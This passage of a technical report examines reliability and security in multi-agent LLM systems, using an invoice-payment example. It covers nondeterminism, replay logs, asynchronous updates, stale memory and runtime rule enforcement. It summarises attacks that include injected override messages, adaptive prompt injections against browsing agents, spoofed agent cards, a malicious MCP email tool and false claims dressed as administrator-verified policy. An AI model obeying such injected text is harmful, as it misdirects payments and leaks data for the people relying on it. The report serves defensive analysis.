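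That removes false alarms but leaves the real instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. A steady average can therefore hide which invoice types an agent handles unreliably.

Variation also makes failures harder to investigate. Suppose the company pays £1,900 against a £1,600 invoice, and an engineer runs the same file through the system again. This time the reading agent records £1,600, and the engineer cannot tell whether someone has fixed the fault or the agent happened to read the digit correctly. According to Steinder and Franke, one of the assumptions of ordinary operating systems that agents break is that engineers can normally reproduce a failure by repeating its inputs.

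### Repeatable, predictable and secure

A system is repeatable if the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. It is predictable if people can work out beforehand what it will do, or at least the limits it will stay within. It is secure if it keeps its stated properties even when an attacker chooses the input.

Repeatability does not guarantee the other two, though people often assume it does. With batch-invariant software and greedy decoding, the reading agent would handle a given invoice the same way every time, but nobody could say what it would do with an invoice it had never seen. A hidden instruction that worked once would work every time under the same conditions, which would help a fraudster. Na and colleagues found an attack of this kind, a false override message to the agent that made the final trading decision. It succeeded on more than 95% of the available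 days and was the most successful attack on an individual role in every repetition.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks that contained injected instructions. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Some of that increase may come from having more tries. Even so, a company that replayed the original injections after every update could get the same low figure each time and learn very little about how its agent would fare against a determined attacker.

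Security does not require repeatability either. However much the three invoice agents vary, the lookup program will still prevent payments to accounts outside the register. The set of accounts the agents can pay is therefore predictable, even though their behaviour is neither repeatable nor predictable in detail.

### What engineers can restore

Fixing the seed takes almost no effort and repeats the random draws, which helps engineers find out whether a change in behaviour came from a new prompt or from chance. It does not remove variation caused by batching or changed data, and Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services offer only best-effort repeatability. A test with a fixed seed also samples just one of the many courses a task could take. If the live system uses other seeds, the test is weak evidence of how that system will behave.

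Deterministic inference also removes the variation due to batching. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the slowdown as 61.5% of throughput, but 42 seconds against 26 is 61.5% more time, or about 38% less throughput. It also reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, cut the overhead to about 34%. The method in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, checks it, and goes back where the check fails. The slowdown then depends roughly on how much of the traffic needs to be repeatable, so the invoice company could limit it by requiring repeatable output only for payment decisions.

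These methods have to run on the model server, so a company that rents its model depends on the provider to offer them. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, so upgrading either can change the answers.

Engineers can investigate an incident by replaying the model's recorded outputs instead of trying to reproduce them. The software saves every model reply and tool result as the agent runs, then feeds them back at the same points during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that labels each model reply with a fingerprint of the full request and returns the saved reply whenever the same request recurs. Replay makes no new model call, so it gives the same result every time.

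*Chronicle* (2026) extends this to regression tests. Engineers choose which parts of the agent to run as new code, and the record supplies the rest. The invoice company could replay the misreading of £1,900 and see whether a new check on amounts stops the payment. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The partial replays detected the fault in every unprotected version and accepted the repaired ones. Six cases is a small sample, but the approach suits agents well because it tests ordinary code against a mistake the model actually made.

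The usefulness of a replay depends on what the log records. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which studies failures in groups of agents, records every model request and reply, every tool call and result, and the order and dependencies between them. The logs in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) kept the decisions and the names of the tools, but did not consistently keep the tools' inputs and results, so nobody could check whether the evidence supported the decisions. The software also entered a default decision whenever it could not read the model's answer, and the log did not mark these entries. Some of the apparent consistency between runs may therefore have come from the default.

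Full logging has to be in place before an incident. The invoice company's log would contain suppliers' bank details, so it would need protecting too. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds that a log is not evidence if anyone can edit it.

Even a perfect recording covers only one run, so it can show why the company paid £1,900 but not how often the agent would make the same mistake. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions, they have to call the live model again because the recording contains no reply to the new text. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents' use of tools, requires a replay from stored outputs to match in every deterministic field. It reports a rerun with live model calls separately, as a "non-deterministic replication".

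## Agents, tools and memory that change at different times

Repeated trials and recorded runs describe a system at the time of testing. A system of several agents seldom stays the same for long, because its agents, tools, models and memory stores change separately. An asynchronous update is a change to one of these parts that the others have not yet received or checked.

Suppose the invoice company tests its three agents together in March and gives the payment agent a new model in April. The March tests did not cover the new combination, and testing the payment agent alone would not show how its new model responds to the checking agent's approvals. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. If five parts each have an old and a new version, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible systems, and testing the all-old and all-new systems covers only two of them.

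### Models, prompts, routers and tools

A company that rents a model often has to move to a new version when the provider retires the old one, and instructions written for the old model may work poorly with the new one. Steinder and Franke cite a 15% drop in task performance caused only by a mismatch between the model and a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads when needed. Skills have no formal statement of their requirements, so software cannot check beforehand whether a skill suits a model.

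A change to a prompt can be just as disruptive, but it looks more harmless. If someone tells the checking agent to write "approved subject to delivery" instead of "held", the payment agent may pay because the message contains the word "approved", even though neither agent's program has changed.

Some systems also use a router, which picks a model for each request according to cost, speed and difficulty. Two similar invoices can go to different models within the same hour. *Securing Agentic AI* reports that attackers can write text that pushes a request to a cheaper model with weaker safety training, and that current monitoring frameworks do not record routing decisions. A company with such a router may not know which model produced its test results.

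A tool's code can change, and so can the definition (name, description and inputs) that the language model reads. MCP clients may keep a copy of the definitions. Since the protocol's revision of 28 July, every tool list has included a freshness time, which sets how long clients can reuse their copy, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Servers can also send notices of changes, but only to clients that have requested them. With a freshness time of one hour and no notices, the reading agent could use an outdated definition for most of that hour. Notices do not always work. In *MCP*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user says that after they added a tool to a server and sent the notice, the new tool was unavailable until the session restarted.

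Old versions of a tool can also stay in use after a new one is released. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has published an account of this as a familiar problem in long-running MCP installations. Someone releases a new version and leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. The old version then keeps giving slightly wrong answers, with no one responsible for it and no date set for shutting it down. The July revision of the protocol provides for at least twelve months' notice before one of the protocol's own features is removed, but this does not cover the tools people build on it.

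### An old record and a new one

Shared memory can change during any task, without an announced release. In the invoice system, the most important shared store is the supplier register. Suppose it also lists each supplier's billing currency, and one supplier switches from euros to pounds. That supplier's next invoice is for 11,000, with no currency stated, against an order with a limit of £10,000. If a euro is worth £0.85, the invoice is within the limit when read in euros (£9,350) but over it when read in pounds.

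The checking agent reads the supplier's record just before staff update it, so it takes the amount as €11,000, converts this to £9,350 and approves the invoice. The payment agent reads the record after the update and prepares a payment of £11,000. The lookup program lets the payment through because the account is on file. Each agent acts correctly on the record it read, but the payment breaks the company's rule that payments against an order never exceed the approved amount.

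| Record the checking agent used | Record the payment agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old (euros) | Old (euros) | The company pays €11,000, worth £9,350 |
| New (pounds) | New (pounds) | The checking agent rejects the invoice as too large |
| Old (euros) | New (pounds) | The checking agent approves £9,350 and the company pays £11,000 |

A test that used either record throughout would pass. Database engineers call concurrent tasks serializable if their combined result is the same as if they had run one at a time, in some order. The update and the handling of the invoice were not serializable, because the rule would have held, with no overpayment, if either had finished before the other began.

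*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a similar failure on a live computer cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of a program. Another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second agent read the faulty version number before the repair. Both reported success, and the cluster was left with a trial copy of the faulty program, ready to receive live traffic. The repair agent's final check listed the new copy, but the agent judged it to be outside its task.

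In ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues chose for their conflicts, uncoordinated agents competing for the same data passed only 13% of trials. Because of that selection, the figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Lyu and colleagues also cite an audit of more than 200 multi-agent runs that traced over a third of failures to misalignment between agents, but that category is much broader than timing faults. Nobody seems to know how common timing faults are. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, says such surveys largely miss them, and treats finding them in production records as an open research question.

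Silent overwrites occur in released software. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one agent's update erased another's. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to the same entry at once and found silent overwrites in all 20 trials. A record can also change while a model is still generating its answer. In Khan's constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the flight booking. During that time the user moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books the flight for 14 June.

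### Correcting what an agent has already read

Updating the register does not update the copy of the record in an agent's context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) measured how much this matters by having agents answer 40 questions from a set of files. The researchers altered a key fact, let the agent read it, and then restored the correct text. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly under four ways of handling the change.

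| What the software did after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warned the agent that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected the old text, or removed it and required a new reading | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Warnings helped when the agent acted on them. In the GLM runs, agents that reread the file after a warning were right in 17 of 18 cases, and those that did not were right in 6 of 22.

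The perfect scores come from a small test in which the software could detect every edit. The prototype tracks only changes made through one editing tool. It also does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already based on the old text. In the invoice example, it could correct the checking agent's copy of the supplier record and still leave the mistaken approval in place.

A related problem is that memory services may discard corrections. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a commercial service by writing pairs of contradictory facts to it. In all 90 cases where the service accepted both facts, it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But a filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates before the service's contradiction detector could examine them. Repetitive wording in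 the test data caused some of these rejections, but Margalit and colleagues could not say how many. A filter that compares wording could still discard a genuine correction, because "this supplier bills in pounds" differs from "this supplier bills in euros" by only one word.

### Weaknesses in the protocols

A2A, the agent-to-agent protocol, can group related tasks under a shared context identifier. *Securing Agentic AI* reports that these contexts have no ownership rules, so any authenticated client that obtains a valid identifier could join the context, read its history or plant text that affects later tasks. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) reports that version 1.0 of A2A requires servers to check authorisation on every operation and limit it to what the caller may access. This addresses much of the problem, because a server that follows the rule should turn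 away a client that merely knows an identifier. The server's operator still has to set the limits correctly.

Agents find one another through agent cards, which list what each agent can do. Agents declare their own capabilities, and the protocol does not test whether these claims are true. A malicious agent can therefore advertise a skill it lacks, receive sensitive work and return invented results. Version 1.0 of the protocol lets publishers sign their cards, and an article from the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". AG2, a software kit for building agents, can check signatures on both stored and newly fetched cards. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do the work or still runs the model it had when its owner signed the card. The agent's permissions separately determine whose authority it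 acts under.

MCP has similar limits. Tools can carry annotations that describe how they behave, but these are only hints, which clients must distrust by default, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The protocol's July revision removed sessions. Akamai, a network security company, says this stops attackers hijacking protocol sessions but leaves each application to manage its own record of what has happened so far, which creates new opportunities for abuse.

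According to *Securing Agentic AI*, many clients never recheck a tool's definition after approving it, which leaves them exposed to rug pulls. Rechecking might still have missed the change to postmark-mcp, a package that agents used to send email. It behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then a release with one added line of code began silently copying every outgoing email to an attacker, and it reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. The earlier releases ran different code, so their good behaviour didn't show that the new one was safe. A test of whether the email arrived would still have passed, because the agents could have kept sending the right messages to the right people.

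### What distributed-systems practice offers

Engineers have dealt with parts that change at different times since long before AI agents existed, and several of their methods carry over.

Version pinning fixes the exact version of each part, so the invoice company could test and release its models, prompts, tools and router settings as a set. An organisation that had pinned postmark-mcp at its fifteenth release would have been safe until it upgraded. But pinning also delays security fixes, and a company can pin a rented model only while the provider offers that version. Memory cannot usefully be pinned, because it is meant to change.

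Signed definitions let a client detect that someone has altered a tool's description since approval, but they do not reveal new behaviour in the code if the description stays the same. If the publisher is the attacker, or has lost control of the signing key, a malicious release will still have a valid signature.

Tracking the order of events would prevent the overpayment. Each supplier record could carry a version number, which the checking agent's software would attach to the agent's approval. Before a payment enters the bank queue, an ordinary program would compare that number with the current one and send the invoice back if they differ.

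A transaction goes further and makes a group of steps behave as if nothing else happened at the same time. One way to do this is to lock every record an agent reads until the agent finishes. Another is to let agents work freely, check at the end whether anything they read has changed, and start again if it has. Both methods suit databases, where a transaction takes milliseconds, better than agents, which can take minutes or hours. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Restarting was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Their own system notifies an agent of changes and lets it redo only the affected steps. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with correctness within 5% of that method. But it relies on the language model to identify which changes matter, and a low-cost model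 got this wrong in 5% of trials.

Khan found lower overheads for transactions. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another, and a method that checks for conflicts at the end added about 8% to token use on one workload. The difference between studies probably reflects how often their agents interfered with one another. Khan also gave machine-checked definitions of several timing faults, three months after *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) noted that no formal definition of consistency existed for memory shared by agents. Khan's proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which most deployed models do not.

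A transaction cannot undo a sent email or a completed bank transfer. The invoice company is in a better position than most, because it can keep the slow work outside the transaction. Its agents can take any amount of time, as long as the final comparison and the submission to the queue happen as one step.

A staged release, which starts a new version on a small share of the work, catches many ordinary faults, but it also requires running two versions side by side. To avoid untested mixtures, the company would have to send each invoice entirely through either the old set of agents or the new one. Even then, if both sets share a memory, an old agent can read a note that a new one wrote.

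### Messages that change the agent that reads them

All these methods treat a message as data passed between programs, but a plain-language message between agents can also change how the receiver behaves. Suppose the reading agent saves a note that a certain supplier's invoices do not need an order number. Every model, prompt and tool is still at its approved version, but the checking agent now follows a different rule. Steinder and Franke point out that ordinary transactions cannot detect conflicts of meaning either. If one agent records that a forecast is rising and another that it is falling, a database can store both entries without any technical error.

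Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how far one wrong statement spreads among agents. In each of six agent frameworks, they put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some systems with agents assigned to review the work. Because models are trained to trust their standing instructions, the experiment shows more about how an error spreads once an agent has accepted it than about how easily an agent accepts one.

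They also fitted a simple model to the results. If each agent that holds the error has a probability β of passing it to a given neighbour in one round, an agent with k such neighbours adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

When all the agents talked to one another, β was about 0.37, so three mistaken neighbours would convince a fourth agent about 75% of the time. In a chain, β was about 0.92. The invoice system is a chain with two handovers, so at that rate an error by the reading agent would reach the payment agent in about 85% of cases (0.92²). The company's figure could be quite different, because its checking agent compares invoices with purchase orders, while Xie and colleagues' agents had other tasks.

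How far an error spreads also depends on which agent it starts in. In two frameworks where a supervising agent directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

When the researchers acted as attackers and inserted false claims into ordinary messages, the way they presented the claims made a large difference. In LangChain, one of the six frameworks, a false claim stated plainly corrupted the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. When the attackers presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it corrupted the result in 85% to 96.7% of runs, depending on the task. According to work cited in *Securing Agentic AI*, malicious instructions can also copy themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents do not share all their messages.

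Adding a second checking agent may give less protection than it seems to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and that agents also drift towards the view the others appear to hold. Two approvals from copies of one model are therefore much weaker evidence than two independent checks.

Xie and colleagues' defence splits each message between agents into claims and compares them with a store of confirmed ones. It blocks claims that contradict the store and, depending on the setting, either verifies unconfirmed claims or marks them as uncertain. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. However, the method could block correct information when facts change. If the store lists a supplier as billing in euros and the supplier switches to pounds, the defence will block the correction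 until someone updates the store.

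## Plans made during execution

Even if the invoice company pins every version and keeps every record current, its agents still plan their steps as they work. The company can list the tools each agent may use. This limits the possible actions but doesn't establish which sequences of them are safe.

Suppose the payment agent is allowed to look up suppliers' bank details and to email suppliers about their payments. Both permissions are reasonable, but the agent could leak one supplier's details by emailing them to another, using only tools on its list. A gateway that checks each action separately would allow both steps unless it tracked where the text in the email came from.

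### Counting the possible paths

An agent that has five tools and takes ten steps can call them in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences. Testing every sequence, at one per minute, would take more than 18 years. A sixth tool raises the number to about 60 million. These counts leave out the variation between runs and the inputs to each call, such as the amount of a payment.

A rule can cover sequences that nobody has listed. Suppose one tool checks an invoice, another submits a payment, and the rule forbids any payment before the first check. Of the 9,765,625 sequences, 59,049 (3¹⁰) use neither tool. In exactly half of the rest, a payment comes before any check, so 4,853,288 sequences break the rule. A monitoring program can catch all of them by recording only whether a check has happened yet.

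This rule is too weak for real use because checking one invoice would permit paying any other. Useful rules must also refer to the data in each call.

### System-wide limits broken by acceptable steps

*Securing Agentic AI* argues that assurance should judge the whole trajectory, and gives two examples in which nobody attacks the system. In one, an agent schedules capacity on a 5G network that reserves a share, called a slice, for public-safety services. The agent gradually lowers that slice's priority. Every reallocation passes its local check, yet the slice ends up missing its recovery time limit. In the other, a hospital agent brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a limit on total observation time in the care pathway.

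Both examples are hypothetical and give no figures, but a small calculation shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose a check allows any change that removes at most 5% of the slice's current capacity. Ten successive 5% cuts would each pass the check but leave the slice with about 60% of its original capacity (0.95¹⁰). The invoice company has the same problem when two £6,000 payments each fit within a £10,000 order but together exceed it.

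A check that compared the slice's current capacity with its original capacity would catch the decline, so any one case can be simple to fix. It is harder to find every system-wide limit in an organisation's policies and the standards it follows, and to write a check for each.

*Securing Agentic AI* argues that existing safeguards are inadequate for plans made during execution. It says that runtime guards check each action without considering what came before, that monitors that predict risk cover only the behaviour in the runs they learned from, and that handwritten rules cover one agent at a time and have no firm basis in the governing policies. These criticisms apply to some systems more than others.

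### Turning a written policy into a rule

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which enforces rules on the order of an agent's tool calls. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One of the shop's policies requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Making this policy enforceable takes three steps.

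1. Someone identifies the tools involved. Here one tool finds a customer by email address and another retrieves the details of an order.
2. They choose a form for the rule. In Agent-C's language, a rule can require that every call to a tool meets a condition, that some call does, that one call has another before it, that one call has another after it, or that two calls happen in a given order.
3. They add conditions on the data. The email search must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to the customer that the search found. Without the condition on ownership, customers could identify themselves correctly and then read somebody else's order.

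Software then translates the rule into formal logic. The invoice company's version could require that, before any payment, the checking tool has approved the same invoice for the same amount.

To apply such rules, Agent-C records each tool call with its inputs, its output and any relevant facts at the time. Some facts, such as which card a customer originally used, never appear in the agent's conversation, so the tools' developers supply small read-only functions to look them up. In one task, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal, although the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, the lookup showed that PayPal was not the original payment method, and the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

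Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If a rule says that an agent must close every file it opens, opening a file does not break the rule, because the agent can still close the file later. But Agent-C cannot force the agent to close it. If the agent tries to finish before doing everything the rules require, Agent-C ends the run in a marked error state, and the proof that whole runs obey the rules covers only runs that end normally. A rule that the payment agent must record every payment afterwards would therefore protect the company less than a rule that it must check every invoice first, because the money would already have been sent by the time anyone discovered that a record was missing.

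### When an agent is about to break a rule

When a model generates a forbidden call, Agent-C makes it generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the call and keep the rest. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request the whole call again. A small open model completed 42% of the shop tasks when Agent-C could discard part of a call, and 37% when it had to regenerate the whole call.

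In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response, and whoever writes the rule chooses the response. For example, a bank transfer may trigger a check of whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, the software pauses and asks the user. The rule could instead stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

*AgentLTL* (2026), which checks rules over whole trajectories, compared two responses to a rule violation on seven models. Blocking the call and warning the model improved compliance for five of them. Ending the run was the worst setting for four, because the agent had no chance to recover. Most failures involved the order of calls, and far fewer involved the choice of tool or the format of its inputs.

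In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern under attack. Ending the task at any violation stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. When the software only explained the violation and let the agent make a new plan, the agent finished 62% of tasks but 12% of attacks succeeded. When the software blocked the suspicious tool call and also explained why, every attack failed and the agent finished 63% of tasks. The invoice company would probably do best to refuse the payment, tell the agent which rule it was about to break, and let it carry on with the other invoices.

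### Enforcement with and without a proof

AgentSpec applies rules as written and offers no proof about the whole run. The criticism that runtime guards ignore history is only partly fair to AgentSpec, because its checks can examine the whole trajectory. But the language has no built-in way to express "before" or "after", so rule writers have to program such conditions by hand.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code in a test with risky programming requests. Their published counts show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw, which is probably how they got "over 90%". They inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. In a household simulator, the agent carried out no hazardous tasks with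 the rules in place, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight test scenarios.

They wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, which could make the results look better than they would be on unfamiliar risks. To limit this, they say, they developed rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest.

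Agent-C comes with a proof that if the trajectory so far satisfies the rules, it will still satisfy them after any tool call Agent-C allows. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec using an open model, Qwen3-32B. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Enforcement | Shop: followed policy | Shop: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
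|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so part of AgentSpec's shortfall may come from how they translated the policy. Stronger models also benefited from enforcement. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of shop runs and 70% of airline runs. In 17 further shop tasks, a user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. The model did so in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

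*Securing Agentic AI* also objects that existing systems cannot detect prohibited trajectories that are new to them. The objection is fair for monitors that learn from past runs, but an Agent-C rule applies to any sequence, including new ones. Agent-C cannot, however, detect a breach of a policy that nobody has turned into a rule.

Enforcement lengthened the average ordinary task from 333 seconds to 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. Wang and colleagues reported that AgentSpec added only a few milliseconds, but they timed the checks alone. The 76-second increase presumably also includes the extra steps that an agent takes after a refusal.

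VeriGuard attempts the proof before the agent runs. A language model turns a request, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, into a short policy program and formal constraints that the program must meet. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help where possible, and tests the program. The Nagini verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the constraints. While the agent runs, the program approves or refuses each action. The proof covers this program, which checks one action at a time and can use information about earlier actions only if they are among its inputs.

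Miculicich and colleagues attacked agents built on four models. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, and with VeriGuard none did. A language model that judged each action, with no proof, also stopped every attack, but agents finished more of their proper work with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63% of tasks under VeriGuard and 40% under the judging model. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof. The proof is meant to cover cases outside the benchmark and may still matter there, but these results cannot show how much. VeriGuard also made no errors in a test of who may see intensive-care records. The paper gives no running cost, though the design needs a language model to extract the program's inputs while the agent works.

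### Estimating the risk ahead

Some hazards build up gradually, so a system that waits for a forbidden action may respond too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025; the system was first called Pro2Guard) gives the example of a household robot that puts a pot on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. Leaving the kitchen is safe at first but becomes more dangerous the longer the robot stays away.

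ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts changes to another in recorded runs. For example, the agent switched the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, so ProbGuard estimates the probability of that change at about 17%. It uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. The table shows the results in a household simulator.

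| What ProbGuard did | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stopped the agent if the chance of staying safe fell below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stopped the agent if it fell below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warned the agent if it fell below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it stopped the agent from completing about five in six of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. A warning preserved most of the work, but the agent could ignore it. The driving tests involved a similar trade-off. With the threshold at 30%, ProbGuard raised no alarms on safe runs and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, though in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead. At 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

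Each check takes under 50 milliseconds in the household tests and about 100 in the driving tests. The method needs between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task, to put the household estimates within ten percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Wang and Wei used 30. They reply that they wanted to find out whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data, not to certify it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an assurance case could not cite the formal guarantee based on only 30 runs.

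The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant to what the agent will do next, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that it does not cover a poor choice of facts. Attacks add a further problem, because an injected instruction can send an agent down paths that were rare or absent in the recorded runs, where the estimates are based on the least data. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) predicts violations only three steps ahead. Its interventions reduced violations in three test environments without significantly harming the agents' performance, but a short horizon gives less warning of slow declines like the one in the 5G example.

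Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework also uses probabilities. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a contract contains conditions that must hold at the start, hard and soft limits on behaviour, governance policies, and ways to recover from a breach, all of which software can enforce while the agent runs. Because agents vary, the framework uses a probabilistic standard, written (p, δ, k), instead of requiring that a contract always hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a contract that holds with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps.

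With p = 0.99, the invoice company would have to allow for about ten failures in every thousand windows. It might accept that for the tone of emails to suppliers, but probably not for payments to unknown accounts. Bensalem and colleagues also report that agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an agent without a contract has no stated limits to check itself against.

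### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these systems depends on something outside its guarantee.

| System | What it offers | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | It applies each rule as written | The author foresaw the risk |
| Agent-C | Every tool call it allows keeps to the rules | The rules match the policy, and nothing else changes the tools' data |
| VeriGuard | The policy program meets its formal constraints | The constraints match the policy, and a language model reads the inputs correctly |
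| ProbGuard | It estimates risk within a known error, given enough runs | The recorded runs and chosen facts represent the live agent |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | A contract holds with a stated probability | The probability still applies to the live agent |

A proof that an agent followed a rule does not show that the rule expresses the policy. Agent-C's "before" rules require at least one earlier call of the right kind. If the company's rule requires only that an approval come before a payment, the payment agent can pay the same invoice twice on one approval, and the proof will hold for both payments. The company would need another rule, on the running total for each order, to prevent this. A benchmark score of 100% also gives no information about whether the rules were right if Kamath and colleagues judged the runs by the same rules that Agent-C enforced, because the score then follows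 from the proof.

Language models can write the rules, with mixed results. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules for the shop. In the one setting they tried, these rules gave the same scores as handwritten ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky code. Some of its rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. A household rule against unsafe pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Miculicich and colleagues accept that VeriGuard's proofs are only as sound as its constraints, and that a person must confirm the constraints match what the user intended.

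The system may also have false information about events. Agent-C assumes that the tools' data is consistent and that no other process changes it. The invoice company cannot guarantee this, because its staff edit the supplier register while the agents work. Some actions in the τ-bench tests needed the customer's approval, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool to record it. The agent calls this tool itself, so a model that misread the customer's reply could record an approval that nobody gave, and the agent would still satisfy the rule. VeriGuard has a similar weakness because it relies on a language model to read the agent's text and fill in the values for the policy program. An injected instruction that misled this model could cause a correctly proved program to approve the wrong payment.

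An agent sometimes lacks the information it needs to tell whether an action breaks company policy. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a test in which tools return ordinary business data without that information. An agent might, for instance, send a file to a colleague without any sign that the colleague isn't allowed to see it. Wu and Gong's enforcement system, which has the missing information and simulates an action's effects before allowing it, judged 93% of cases correctly under conditions they describe as favourable. When they reviewed all 600 test runs by hand, they had to change 32 of the original answer labels.

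Rules that span several agents are even harder to enforce. If each of the invoice company's agents had its own copy of Agent-C, the checking agent's approval would appear in one record and the payment in another. A rule requiring approval before payment would then block every payment, unless the company let it rely on a message from the checking agent. *Securing Agentic AI* is right that much existing enforcement has this limit. One exception is FORGE, a monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which links events by cause in a single graph that can cover several agents and tools. A rule in FORGE can allow a payment only if the required approval is among the events that led to it. FORGE treats the agent as untrusted and does not need the language model to recognise an attack.

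*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measures how several agents with contracts perform together, without assuming that their failures are independent. Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless call extending to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in the runtime assurance of agents. This is difficult partly because a monitor can use only the events that reach it. If a supplier's agent prepares an invoice on the supplier's computers, the company receives the invoice but no record of the steps that produced it.

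## Threat modelling for agent systems

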